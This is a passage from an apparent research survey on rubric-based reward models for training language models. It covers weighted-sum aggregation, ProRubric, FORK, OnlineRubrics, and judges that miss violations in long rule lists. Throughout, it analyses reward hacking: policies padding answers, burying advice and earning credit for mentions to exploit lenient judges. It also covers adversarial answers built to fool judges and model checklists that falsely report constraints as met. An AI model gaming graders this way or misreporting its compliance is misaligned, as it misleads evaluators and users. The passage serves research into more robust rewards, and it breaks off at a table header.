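To test whether the weighted sum just had the wrong weights, the team kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the weights. They multiplied the weights of critical criteria (13.5% of the total) by 3, set the weights of formatting items (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to 0, and gave criteria about needless tests (2.6%) a weight of −1.

Appropriateness was 25.3, against 26.0 with the original weights, and coverage was 32.0, against 32.1. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Answers became slightly longer. The team concludes that changing the weights did not fix the problem because the reward still scored each criterion separately and added up the results. Tripling a weight increases the penalty for a critical failure, but the policy can still make up the lost points on easy criteria.

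Suppose a rubric had 30 criteria with equal weights. After the change, about four critical criteria would have a weight of 3 and twenty ordinary ones a weight of 1. The critical criteria would hold about 38% of the positive weight instead of 13.5%, but meeting any three ordinary criteria could still make up for missing a critical one. For a weighted sum to rank every response that misses a critical criterion below every response that meets them all, each critical criterion would need a weight above 20. Tripling is enough in the recall rubric, which has only six non-essential items. The experiment therefore rules out a moderate correction to a long checklist, but it doesn't show what much heavier weights would do.

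The penalty for needless tests applied only to tests that a criterion already named. A deduction of 1 is also small compared with the weights in these rubrics, which average about 7 in the car-accident example.

Heavier weights cause another problem when the policy buries its key advice instead of omitting it. The team compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on the physicians' criteria with those of Doubao-lite, a close relative of the training judge. The share of criteria on which Doubao-lite accepted an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after training with the weighted sum. If the training judge gives full credit for a referral buried two pages into an answer, tripling the weight triples that credit.

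A further experiment suggests that a heavy weight can help when it is on the right criterion. The team added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was the checklist's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. The ordinary weighted sum then reached 34.2 for appropriateness, almost as high as with grouping, and coverage rose to 33.7. With the same addition, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single rating 44.1.

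The team leaves this item out of ProRubric because it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But it supports Mahmoud and colleagues' earlier diagnosis that rubrics leave out too much of what a response should avoid. Aggregation and missing criteria both seem to have contributed to the collapse, and correcting either recovered roughly a third of the loss.

### Length, learning limits and judges

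Halving the response limit made the weighted-sum policy's answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't cover brief answers. When both policies answered again with a limit of 2,048 tokens, ProRubric won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine. However, the limit may have cut off more of the weighted-sum policy's answers, because that policy normally writes more.

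Another control was a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model. A larger coefficient, β, keeps the policy closer to that model.

| β | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
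| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the weighted sum, the small penalties removed most of the coverage gain without improving appropriateness. The large penalty restored most of the appropriateness but left the policy close to where it started, and the team says it stopped learning. ProRubric with a β of 0.01 looks like a useful compromise. It kept almost half of ProRubric's coverage gain and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. The team had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 10 points at a β of 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04. The actual leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

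Changing the evaluation judge affected the scores far more than the ranking of the methods. The untrained model scored 78.0 for appropriateness with Doubao-lite, 54.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33.7 with GPT-5.6-luna, but all three judges scored the weighted sum well below both the untrained model and ProRubric. GPT-5.6-luna gave ProRubric 20.3, slightly less than grouping only (22.4) or the single rating (21.6), so the benefit of rewriting the criteria is less certain than the benefit of no longer adding them up one by one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, so its scores could have favored them. When Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, appropriateness was 38.1, compared with 39.8 in the matching run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's groups.

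Tests on finished answers can easily miss an effect like this. In *From Structure to Validity*, combining the same verdicts through a tree of groups instead of a flat list lowered accuracy at picking the better of two answers by 0.6 points with one judge and 1.7 with another. But those groups used weighted averages, a different design, and no policy had spent 300 training steps learning which points were easy to earn.

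The same work points to a risk in asking for one verdict per group. The team planted violations in otherwise correct answers and asked judges to identify exactly which criteria failed. In all six comparisons, judges who first picked out the groups that looked faulty, and then checked only those, did worse than judges who checked every criterion. A fault missed at the group level goes undetected because its criteria are never checked individually. Judges did best when they checked each criterion alongside its group's description.

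### Mixed results in science, dialogue and writing

The team trained separate policies in three other domains and scored 200 answers from each on four general criteria: whether the response addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
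|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in every domain, and writing improved with either reward. The collapse was far worse in medicine than elsewhere. The team attributes this to medical criteria often rewarding a mere mention, whereas science criteria require work such as deriving an equation. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Even in science, adding relevant material that no one had requested raised the reward, so the policy wrote longer, less focused answers.

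Writing rubrics gave almost as much credit for unrequested material as medical rubrics did, and the team can't yet explain why the writing still improved. The science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the team can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of checklist length.

In dialogue, a single rating or simple grouping did about as well as ProRubric. In science, each recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewritten criteria mattered more there than the change in aggregation.

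Two judge models disagreed about whether the science answers got worse after training. In blind comparisons between the untrained model and the weighted-sum policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but more repetitive, and the judges differed on whether the completeness justified the length.

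Across seven standard benchmarks, ProRubric averaged 46.9 with the 4B model, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum and 39.2 for the untrained model. The weighted sum scored slightly higher on ResearchQA, 62.9 to 61.1, which rewards thorough coverage of a research topic. ProRubric's policy tended to summarize the main methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the weighted-sum policy listed.

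## Heavier penalties for listed errors: long and inaccurate medical answers

Checklist training may make medical answers long and inaccurate. Ryu and colleagues tried to correct this by deducting more points for the errors on the checklist, but found little improvement. Earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues helps explain why, because it separates the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubrics and measures how few errors the rubrics list.

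### A panel to check the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, a team at Scale AI that includes Gunjal, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with RubricHub's checklists. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training judge was either GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that makes many mistakes, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. Three stronger models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the results as a panel.

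The panel first applied the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between the two scores came from the judge. It then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without seeing a rubric. If careful judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric but the original model when they don't, the rubric itself favors worse answers, and a better training judge won't solve the problem.

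The team measured the judge's part in this by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted over the previous 25 steps and calculating the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly earned credit came from the judge's mistakes. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed a similar rise. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

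GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, which fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement. For example, if a recall notice had to promise a refund and explain how to get it, the judge might accept one that only promised the refund. In 35%, it credited something that the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

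Using a stronger judge improved the policy's HealthBench score. With the weaker judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. The decline did not show in the weaker judge's own scores, which were still at or near their highest when training ended.

The team found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

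### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

Even with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, training produced medical answers that the panel disliked. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but it preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

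These ratings favor short answers, though, because the judges were instructed to score factual correctness by the number of errors, not by their share of the claims. An answer that doubles in length with the same error rate therefore gets a lower score. The judges were also instructed to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a defensible standard for medical advice, but it means that lower scores for factual correctness partly reflect length. In a separate analysis, the team found that as the answers to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they contained more incorrect claims but not a higher proportion of them.

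To find out what the rubrics reward, the team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. The table shows each type's share of the weight and how often the answers met criteria of that type before and after training. It omits criteria that fit neither type, which carry 1.1% of the weight.

| What the criteria ask for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
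|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Particular things left out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

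Scores for safety disclaimers improved most, and a policy can often meet those criteria with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Scores fell on criteria that require something to be absent from the answer, and the whole decline came from those that prohibit something specific, such as inventing the eligibility rules for a treatment.

That decline barely lowered the reward. After weighting, changes on the presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the average score, and changes on the absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2. If only the weights changed and the answers stayed the same, the trained model would still score higher until absence-based criteria held about 88% of the total weight. A policy trained with different weights would have written different answers, but the calculation suggests that the listed errors cover little of what the panel disliked.

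Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis with HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and found a milder version of the same pattern. The overall rating, which judges gave without a rubric, fell by only 0.24. They link the smaller effects to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics. But that balance can't explain the smaller drop in the rating, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. The prompts may have suited the trained model better.

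The team describes the link between unbalanced rubrics and worse answers as a correlation, and it trained only once per setting. It suggests testing heavier weights for some categories next.

### Raising the weights of listed errors

Ryu and colleagues ran that experiment with the same policy and medical prompts, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. While grading each response, the judge also chose a new weight for every absence-based criterion. It considered how much of the answer's value the criterion protects and how much damage the response's violation did, or would have done had there been one. The new weight could be several times the highest on the list but never lower than the original. Ryu and colleagues instructed the judge to make the penalty for a violation at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence-based criteria.

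The penalty therefore depended on both importance and severity, like the deductions in Ant Group's table, but here the judge chose the numbers. In the results below, coverage is a percentage, and precision is the percentage of the answers' sentences that were necessary and correct. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

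| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary weights | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Heavier weights for absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 | 18.5 |

Heavier weights raised the win rate on the medical test set from 3.1% to 8.5% but lowered it on HealthBench from 7.1% to 6.3%. The answers were still almost four times as long as the untrained model's, and a slightly smaller share of their sentences was worth including. GPT-5.4 still rated the untrained model's answers higher on the great majority of prompts.

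Some of this failure may come from the details of the method. Ryu and colleagues don't report how far the judge raised the weights. If it tripled them all, absence-based criteria would have risen from 8.6% of the total weight to about 22%, leaving plenty of presence-based credit to make up for violations. The judge also classed a criterion as absence-based if any part of it prohibited something, even if most of it required content, so some of the heavier weights increased the reward for adding material too. The paper doesn't report whether the policy committed fewer of the listed errors, so the penalties' effect on those errors is unknown.

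### Errors that no criterion names

Much heavier weights would not remove a more basic limit. If one response meets every criterion that another meets, plus a few more, then any set of positive weights gives the first response at least as high a score, whatever else it contains.

A fifth recall notice, E, meets all eight requirements but falsely adds that the product is safe to use once it has cooled. If the judge still accepts the stop-use warning, E scores 1.00 under the importance weights and B scores 0.85. Raising the warning's weight to 100 doesn't change their order, because both notices contain the warning. The false sentence violates no requirement on the list, so raising a weight can't penalize it.

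Padding can also go unpenalized. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer gets all 9 even if it adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate.

They also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. In their model, the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some unlisted ones. If g is the update that the true reward would produce and h is the update that the rubric produces, then

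size of (g − h) ≤ L × (sum of the absolute weights of the unlisted criteria)

where L measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric lowers this limit. The model assumes that the listed weights are already right, so the result doesn't rule out gains from correcting them. It also gives only a maximum, and the actual difference could be much smaller.

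A broad criterion can cover every error at once. For the last row of the table above, Ryu and colleagues added two such criteria to each rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. These helped on HealthBench but made little difference on the medical test set.

One likely reason is that a long answer gets only one yes-or-no verdict on each item. If an answer has 60 sentences and each is independently correct 95% of the time, the whole answer is free of errors only 4.6% of the time. In 47% of groups of sixteen answers, none would pass, so the criterion would contribute nothing to the update from those groups. An answer with twenty errors also loses no more than an answer with one. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing either item by meeting others, which is the weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*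 describes.

### Scoring every sentence

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, measures how much of an answer helps to meet the criteria. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge lists the sentences that help to meet it. These sentences share one credit equally, so if K sentences give the same advice, each gets 1/K. A sentence's total is the sum of its credits from all the criteria.

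The judge then sets a minimum total for that answer, and any sentence with a lower total counts as unnecessary. A question that calls for a long list needs a low minimum, because many sentences may legitimately share one criterion's credit. The judge separately checks the facts in each sentence and marks the whole sentence incorrect if it contains a single error.

Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. With R for coverage, the reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

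(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives coverage more influence, and a β below 1 gives precision more. The harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. With β at 1, an answer with full coverage and a precision of 0.25 gets 0.40, while a simple average would give it 0.625. When the team trained with a simple average instead, the policy made up for missing content with precision. Coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, and precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

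The next table applies FORK, with β = 1, to the recall notices. It assumes that every sentence in notices A to D is necessary and correct, and that E has eight useful sentences plus the false one. F is E with eleven sentences of padding added, and is still within the word limit.

| Notice | Coverage | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no stop-use warning) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
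| C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| D (no warning or batches) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| E (complete, one false sentence) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| F (E with padding) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

FORK handles padding well. It ranks F last, whereas the importance weights would tie F for first place. However, E still beats B because the fact check records whether a sentence contains an error but not how serious the error is, so a false statement about safety is penalized no more than a wrong street number. FORK also adds no extra penalty for essential omissions. In a group of only A to D, the advantages would be +0.25, +0.87, +0.57 and −1.69, so training would still slightly reinforce the notice without a warning.

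The necessity credits also don't depend on importance. Each criterion has one credit to share, whatever its weight in the coverage score, so a sentence that serves only an optional requirement can count as fully necessary.

### What FORK gains and what it costs

For comparison, Ryu and colleagues also trained with a simpler reward. The judge compared each response with one from the original model, considered coverage, correctness and necessity together, and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

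| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

(The paper's abstract says that FORK raised the win rates from 10.6% and 22.1%. Those figures belong to another method in the comparison, not to the ordinary reward.)

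FORK more than doubled precision and cut the answers to less than half their length. It lowered coverage by 3.2 points on the medical test set and 0.7 on HealthBench. Setting β to 1.25 removed the coverage loss on the medical test set, giving 35.8% coverage and 49.0% precision. Raising β from 1.25 to 2 lowered coverage slightly and precision much more. In science, where the team used a β of 1.25, coverage was lower than with the ordinary reward by 1.0 point on the main test set and 5.5 points on ResearchQA.

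The overall preference reward achieved nearly the same win rates as FORK without evaluating individual sentences, so FORK's main advantage is that it keeps more of the required content. FORK also adds several judging tasks for every response. Judges were less reliable at one of these, deciding which sentences are necessary, than at most of the others.

FORK also reduced the listed errors without changing their weights. With β at 1.25, answers met 42.9% of the absence-based criteria, compared with 40.4% before training and 37.2% after training with ordinary weights. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's policy 4.81 for factual correctness, slightly below the untrained model's 4.90 but well above the 3.77 for the ordinary reward's policy. FORK's overall lead over the untrained model came from completeness and safety.

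All these win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main evaluation used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favor short answers. Ryu and colleagues repeated part of it with Rezaei and colleagues' instructions, which tell the judge to consider depth and detail and to disregard length. The win rate of one FORK variant, which used precision criteria that a model wrote before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The paper leaves the ordinary and reweighted rewards out of this second comparison, so their win rates of 3.1% and 8.5% might also have been much higher under these instructions.

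Still, the longest answers have faults that don't depend on a judge's taste. One answer from the policy with ordinary weights, about allergic coughing, signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts again. It recommends the same three antihistamines four times before breaking off mid-sentence. A science answer calculates the work done by a force correctly, then adds a verification step that contradicts the result. FORK would count the repetitions and the failed check against precision, even though no criterion mentions them.

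### Writing new criteria during training

Defenders of rubrics can reply that if the policy develops a new fault, someone can add a criterion for it to the list so that it can be penalized.

Rezaei and colleagues automate this in OnlineRubrics. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses. Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The language model looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs that a response is exploiting the rubric, and turns them into new criteria. It then merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the rubric before the rewards are computed. The new criteria all have positive weights, so the language model has to word a fault as something to avoid, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

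The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests with human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that compares responses in pairs, ordinary rubric training raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%. But the length-corrected win rate hardly changed (28.2% to 28.0%), so longer responses probably accounted for most of the gain. OnlineRubrics, with the previous step's policy as the control, reached 55.0%, or 30.4% after the correction. It also beat a fixed set of general requirements on every test.

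In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, OnlineRubrics had the highest coverage, 38.7%, but its answers still averaged 8,736 characters. Its win rates were 10.6% and 22.1%, figures that the abstract misattributes. These were better than with heavier weights but far below FORK's. The policy met no more of the original absence-based criteria than it did with the ordinary reward. One reason may be that two responses differ mostly in content that one of them lacks. When Rezaei and colleagues grouped the new criteria by theme, preventing exploitation accounted for only 7.7% of the samples. A method that mostly adds criteria for content to include can make the imbalance worse.

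*DR Tulu* handles faults more directly. GPT-4.1 reads all the responses in a group, along with the documents the policy found online, and writes positive criteria for strengths missing from the rubric and negative ones for faults. The system removes any added criterion on which every response gets the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. But it removes a criterion for a fault that every response shares, and one for a fault that the policy has just stopped committing. The second kind of fault could then return until GPT-4.1 writes another criterion for it. Criteria written before training stay in the rubric throughout.

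A small experiment shows a fault that no one would think to list. The team trained a model on a single request for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The rubric's only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper on the subject. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code. With evolving rubrics, the system added negative criteria against the code, which then appeared less often than in a run with the fixed rubric. However, a rubric with one criterion is unusually easy to improve. In full-scale training, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by at most 2 points, although the gap widened as training continued.

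Researchers can also improve the list before training starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 compare strong responses from several models and revise the rubric to capture what distinguished the best ones. The policy's win rate began to fall after about 60 steps with the initial medical rubrics and after about 160 with rubrics refined over several rounds, so better criteria delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training and presents this as a complement to methods that act during training. *Rubric Dropout* is one of those methods, but dropping criteria at random can't penalize an error that was never on the list.

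New criteria can be combined with heavy penalties. In CARE, giving each newly added requirement a veto worked better than averaging it with the old ones. The veto applied to faults the policy had already shown, whereas Ryu and colleagues' heavier weights applied only to errors that someone had predicted before training.

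## Judges that overlook or misgrade violations: checking answers against many rules

A longer rubric can cover more faults, but it also gives the judge more to check. To save money, some researchers have the judge give verdicts on the whole list in one call. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that a judge given a rule in a long list is less likely to report a violation than one given the rule alone.

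### The same rule, alone and among 57

The rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Liao and colleagues shortened each of its 57 rules to one line, such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". They collected 500 exchanges, each a user's prompt and an AI system's response, and used six models as judges to check whether the responses broke the rules. The judges were Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

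In one setting, the judge saw all 57 rules and had to give a verdict on each before giving an overall verdict. In the other, it saw one rule per call. The team ran every call five times.

Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. In almost every case, the judge found fewer violations with the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational". But Liao and colleagues also report lenient shifts on 15 of the 20 rules at the Model Spec's highest level of authority. All six judges were less likely to report a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives the model was not given.

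In one exchange, a parent wanted a yes-or-no answer about giving a 10-year-old melatonin, and the response suggested doses and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it saw the full list, it raised the same concern but dismissed it as minor and found no violations. In another exchange, a passenger who had been drinking asked whether to take over from a driver who was more drunk, and the response said yes. When GPT-OSS-120B saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, it considered the rule at length and reported a violation. When it saw the full list, it wrote two short sentences about that rule and passed the response.

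The team also compared each overall verdict with the verdict that the separate calls implied, where a single violation meant the response failed the whole set. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase could come from false alarms adding up across the separate calls. If each call gives a false alarm only 1% of the time, 57 calls will produce at least one for 44% of compliant responses. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency.

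Neither comparison establishes which verdict is right. A judge given only the rule "Be concise and conversational" may fault a long answer that another rule, on thoroughness, would justify. It is sensible to excuse that answer, but not to excuse dangerous medical advice because the other 56 rules appear to be satisfied. The Model Spec has no set of correct verdicts that would distinguish the two cases.

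### Training the judge to agree with itself

Liao and colleagues tried to remove the conflict by training Gemma-4-31B with GRPO. The judge's reward was the probability that its overall verdict matched the one implied by the untrained model's separate calls. On exchanges unseen in training, the rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's full-list verdicts but only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, and the judge's reasoning about the full list grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. The training therefore worked mostly by changing how the judge handled the list.

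The training taught the judge consistency, though, and the judge would also have learned any mistakes in the separate verdicts. According to the paper, training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. The team did not train a policy with the improved judge.

Remedies that used fewer resources were less reliable. Requiring a verdict on every rule, instead of asking whether the response broke any, reduced the conflict for three judges and increased it for two. Telling the judges which rules outrank others also reduced it for three and increased it for two. Automatically rewriting the rules to make them less ambiguous did better with Gemma. The two best rule lists this produced each resolved the conflict in about a fifth of the exchanges and created a new one in 4%. Both lists included explicit priorities and exemptions.

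Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found similar instability with lists about as long as a training rubric. They compared joint and separate verdicts on up to ten criteria per HealthBench answer. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. The errors could be lenient or harsh. In one example, judging three criteria together raised one score from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2.

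Their remedy also trains the judge to reason about each item in a list as it would about that item alone. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of research answers with fully matching scores from 22% to 59%. But on HealthBench, its joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's less often after training (73.1%) than before (77.3%). Before training, its separate verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1's only 72.9% of the time, so they were a poor standard for this judge to copy. The three other judges' joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's slightly more often after training.

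### When people say "violated" and the judge says "stretched"

A judge can also notice a violation but grade it too leniently. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compares a judge's severity grades with people's. In its benchmark, DriftBench, a model writes a research proposal within five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. In some conversations, the user then keeps asking for changes, for example to make the proposal more novel. A constraint can end up satisfied, stretched (pushed to its limit or handled ambiguously) or violated.

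Three people labelled each constraint, and Kruthof took the middle label. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, except for proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged. On the 486 constraints that both people and the judge labelled, the results were:

| Label | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 425 | 460 |
| Stretched | 34 | 26 |
| Violated | 27 | 0 |

People found 12.6% of the constraints unmet, while the judge found 5.3%. The judge overlooked 21 of the 27 violations, marking them as satisfied. The grades also differed in the larger samples, where the judge graded 450 of its 470 unmet constraints as "stretched" and people graded 59 of their 106 as "violated".

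The gap may be wider because the judge read each model's closing checklist, which Kruthof hid from the human raters. These checklists almost always listed the constraints as met, even those the judge found unmet, and may have misled the judge in the same way as the "all instructions are followed" remarks in the AdvancedIF experiment. Disagreement among the human raters may also widen the gap, since three of them reported 31, 46 and 86 violations in the same 55 proposals.

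The judge's instructions matter at least as much. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, found a clear violation in only 9% of the noncompliant proposals from conversations with repeated requests for changes. With more skeptical instructions, in a test on five of the seven models, the figure was 87%. Whether a judge labels a requirement stretched or violated may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the proposal.

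A severity-based penalty magnifies this kind of leniency. If every constraint were a "correct rule" in Ant Group's penalty table, with "stretched" as a minor violation (0.04) and "violated" as a critical one (0.25), people's labels would produce a total penalty of 34 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.25 = 8.11, and the judge's would produce 26 × 0.04 = 1.04. The judge finds less than half as many failures as people do, but would deduct only about an eighth as much. If "violated" were a major violation (0.12) instead, the total penalty from people's labels would be 4.4 times the judge's.

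The judge leaves some flagrant violations unpenalized and deducts for borderline ones. GRPO would cancel an error that shrank every penalty equally, but it can't cancel uneven errors like these. If the judge also grades nearly every failure it notices as minor, the deduction depends almost entirely on importance, and the severity grades use extra compute while adding little information.

A rubric's author can leave the judge less discretion by defining the grades separately for each essential requirement. For the requirement to list the affected batches, "minor" might mean that one number is missing, and "critical" that the list is absent or contains a wrong number. This would also correct a flaw in the general definitions, which penalized wrong batch numbers less than leaving out the list.

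### Testing a judge with deliberately bad answers

Testing a training judge only on ordinary responses is not enough, because the policy will find responses that the judge handles badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a paper from a Huawei team, therefore tests its judge on both ordinary and deliberately faulty answers. The team had used reinforcement learning to train this judge, whose verdicts feed the gate described earlier, to match the combined verdicts of several stronger models.

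On 1,000 ordinary responses, the judge graded 95.0% of criteria correctly, up from 71.7% before its training. It graded every criterion correctly for 87.3% of responses, up from 51.9%. The rubrics averaged only 3.15 criteria, and a judge with 95% accuracy and independent errors would get a similar result, about 85%. With 57 Model Spec rules to check, the same judge would grade all of them correctly for only about 5% of responses. The correct labels came from other models, so the audit can't detect mistakes that those models share with the judge.

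The team also constructed 1,000 faulty responses, 250 each of four types, and measured how often the judge gave them undeserved credit. The adversarial responses came from deliberate attempts to find the judge's weaknesses.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
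| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checks by a program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

In the standard setup, the judge extracts values for a program to check, without seeing the correct values. Removing the program raised the false-pass rate from 18.0% to 21.2% on adversarial answers and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never reach a conclusion. Accuracy on ordinary responses rose slightly, so a team that measured only that accuracy would have chosen the judge without the program, even though it is easier to exploit.

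Program checks still depend on what the judge extracts. On adversarial answers, false passes were more common on criteria a program checked (21.4%) than on those the judge decided directly (13.7%). The two methods were applied to different criteria, so this difference doesn't mean that using a program increased false passes.

A judge's reliability also varies with the question. To choose a judge for FORK, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

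| Type of judgment | Chosen judge (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | Range across the five candidates |
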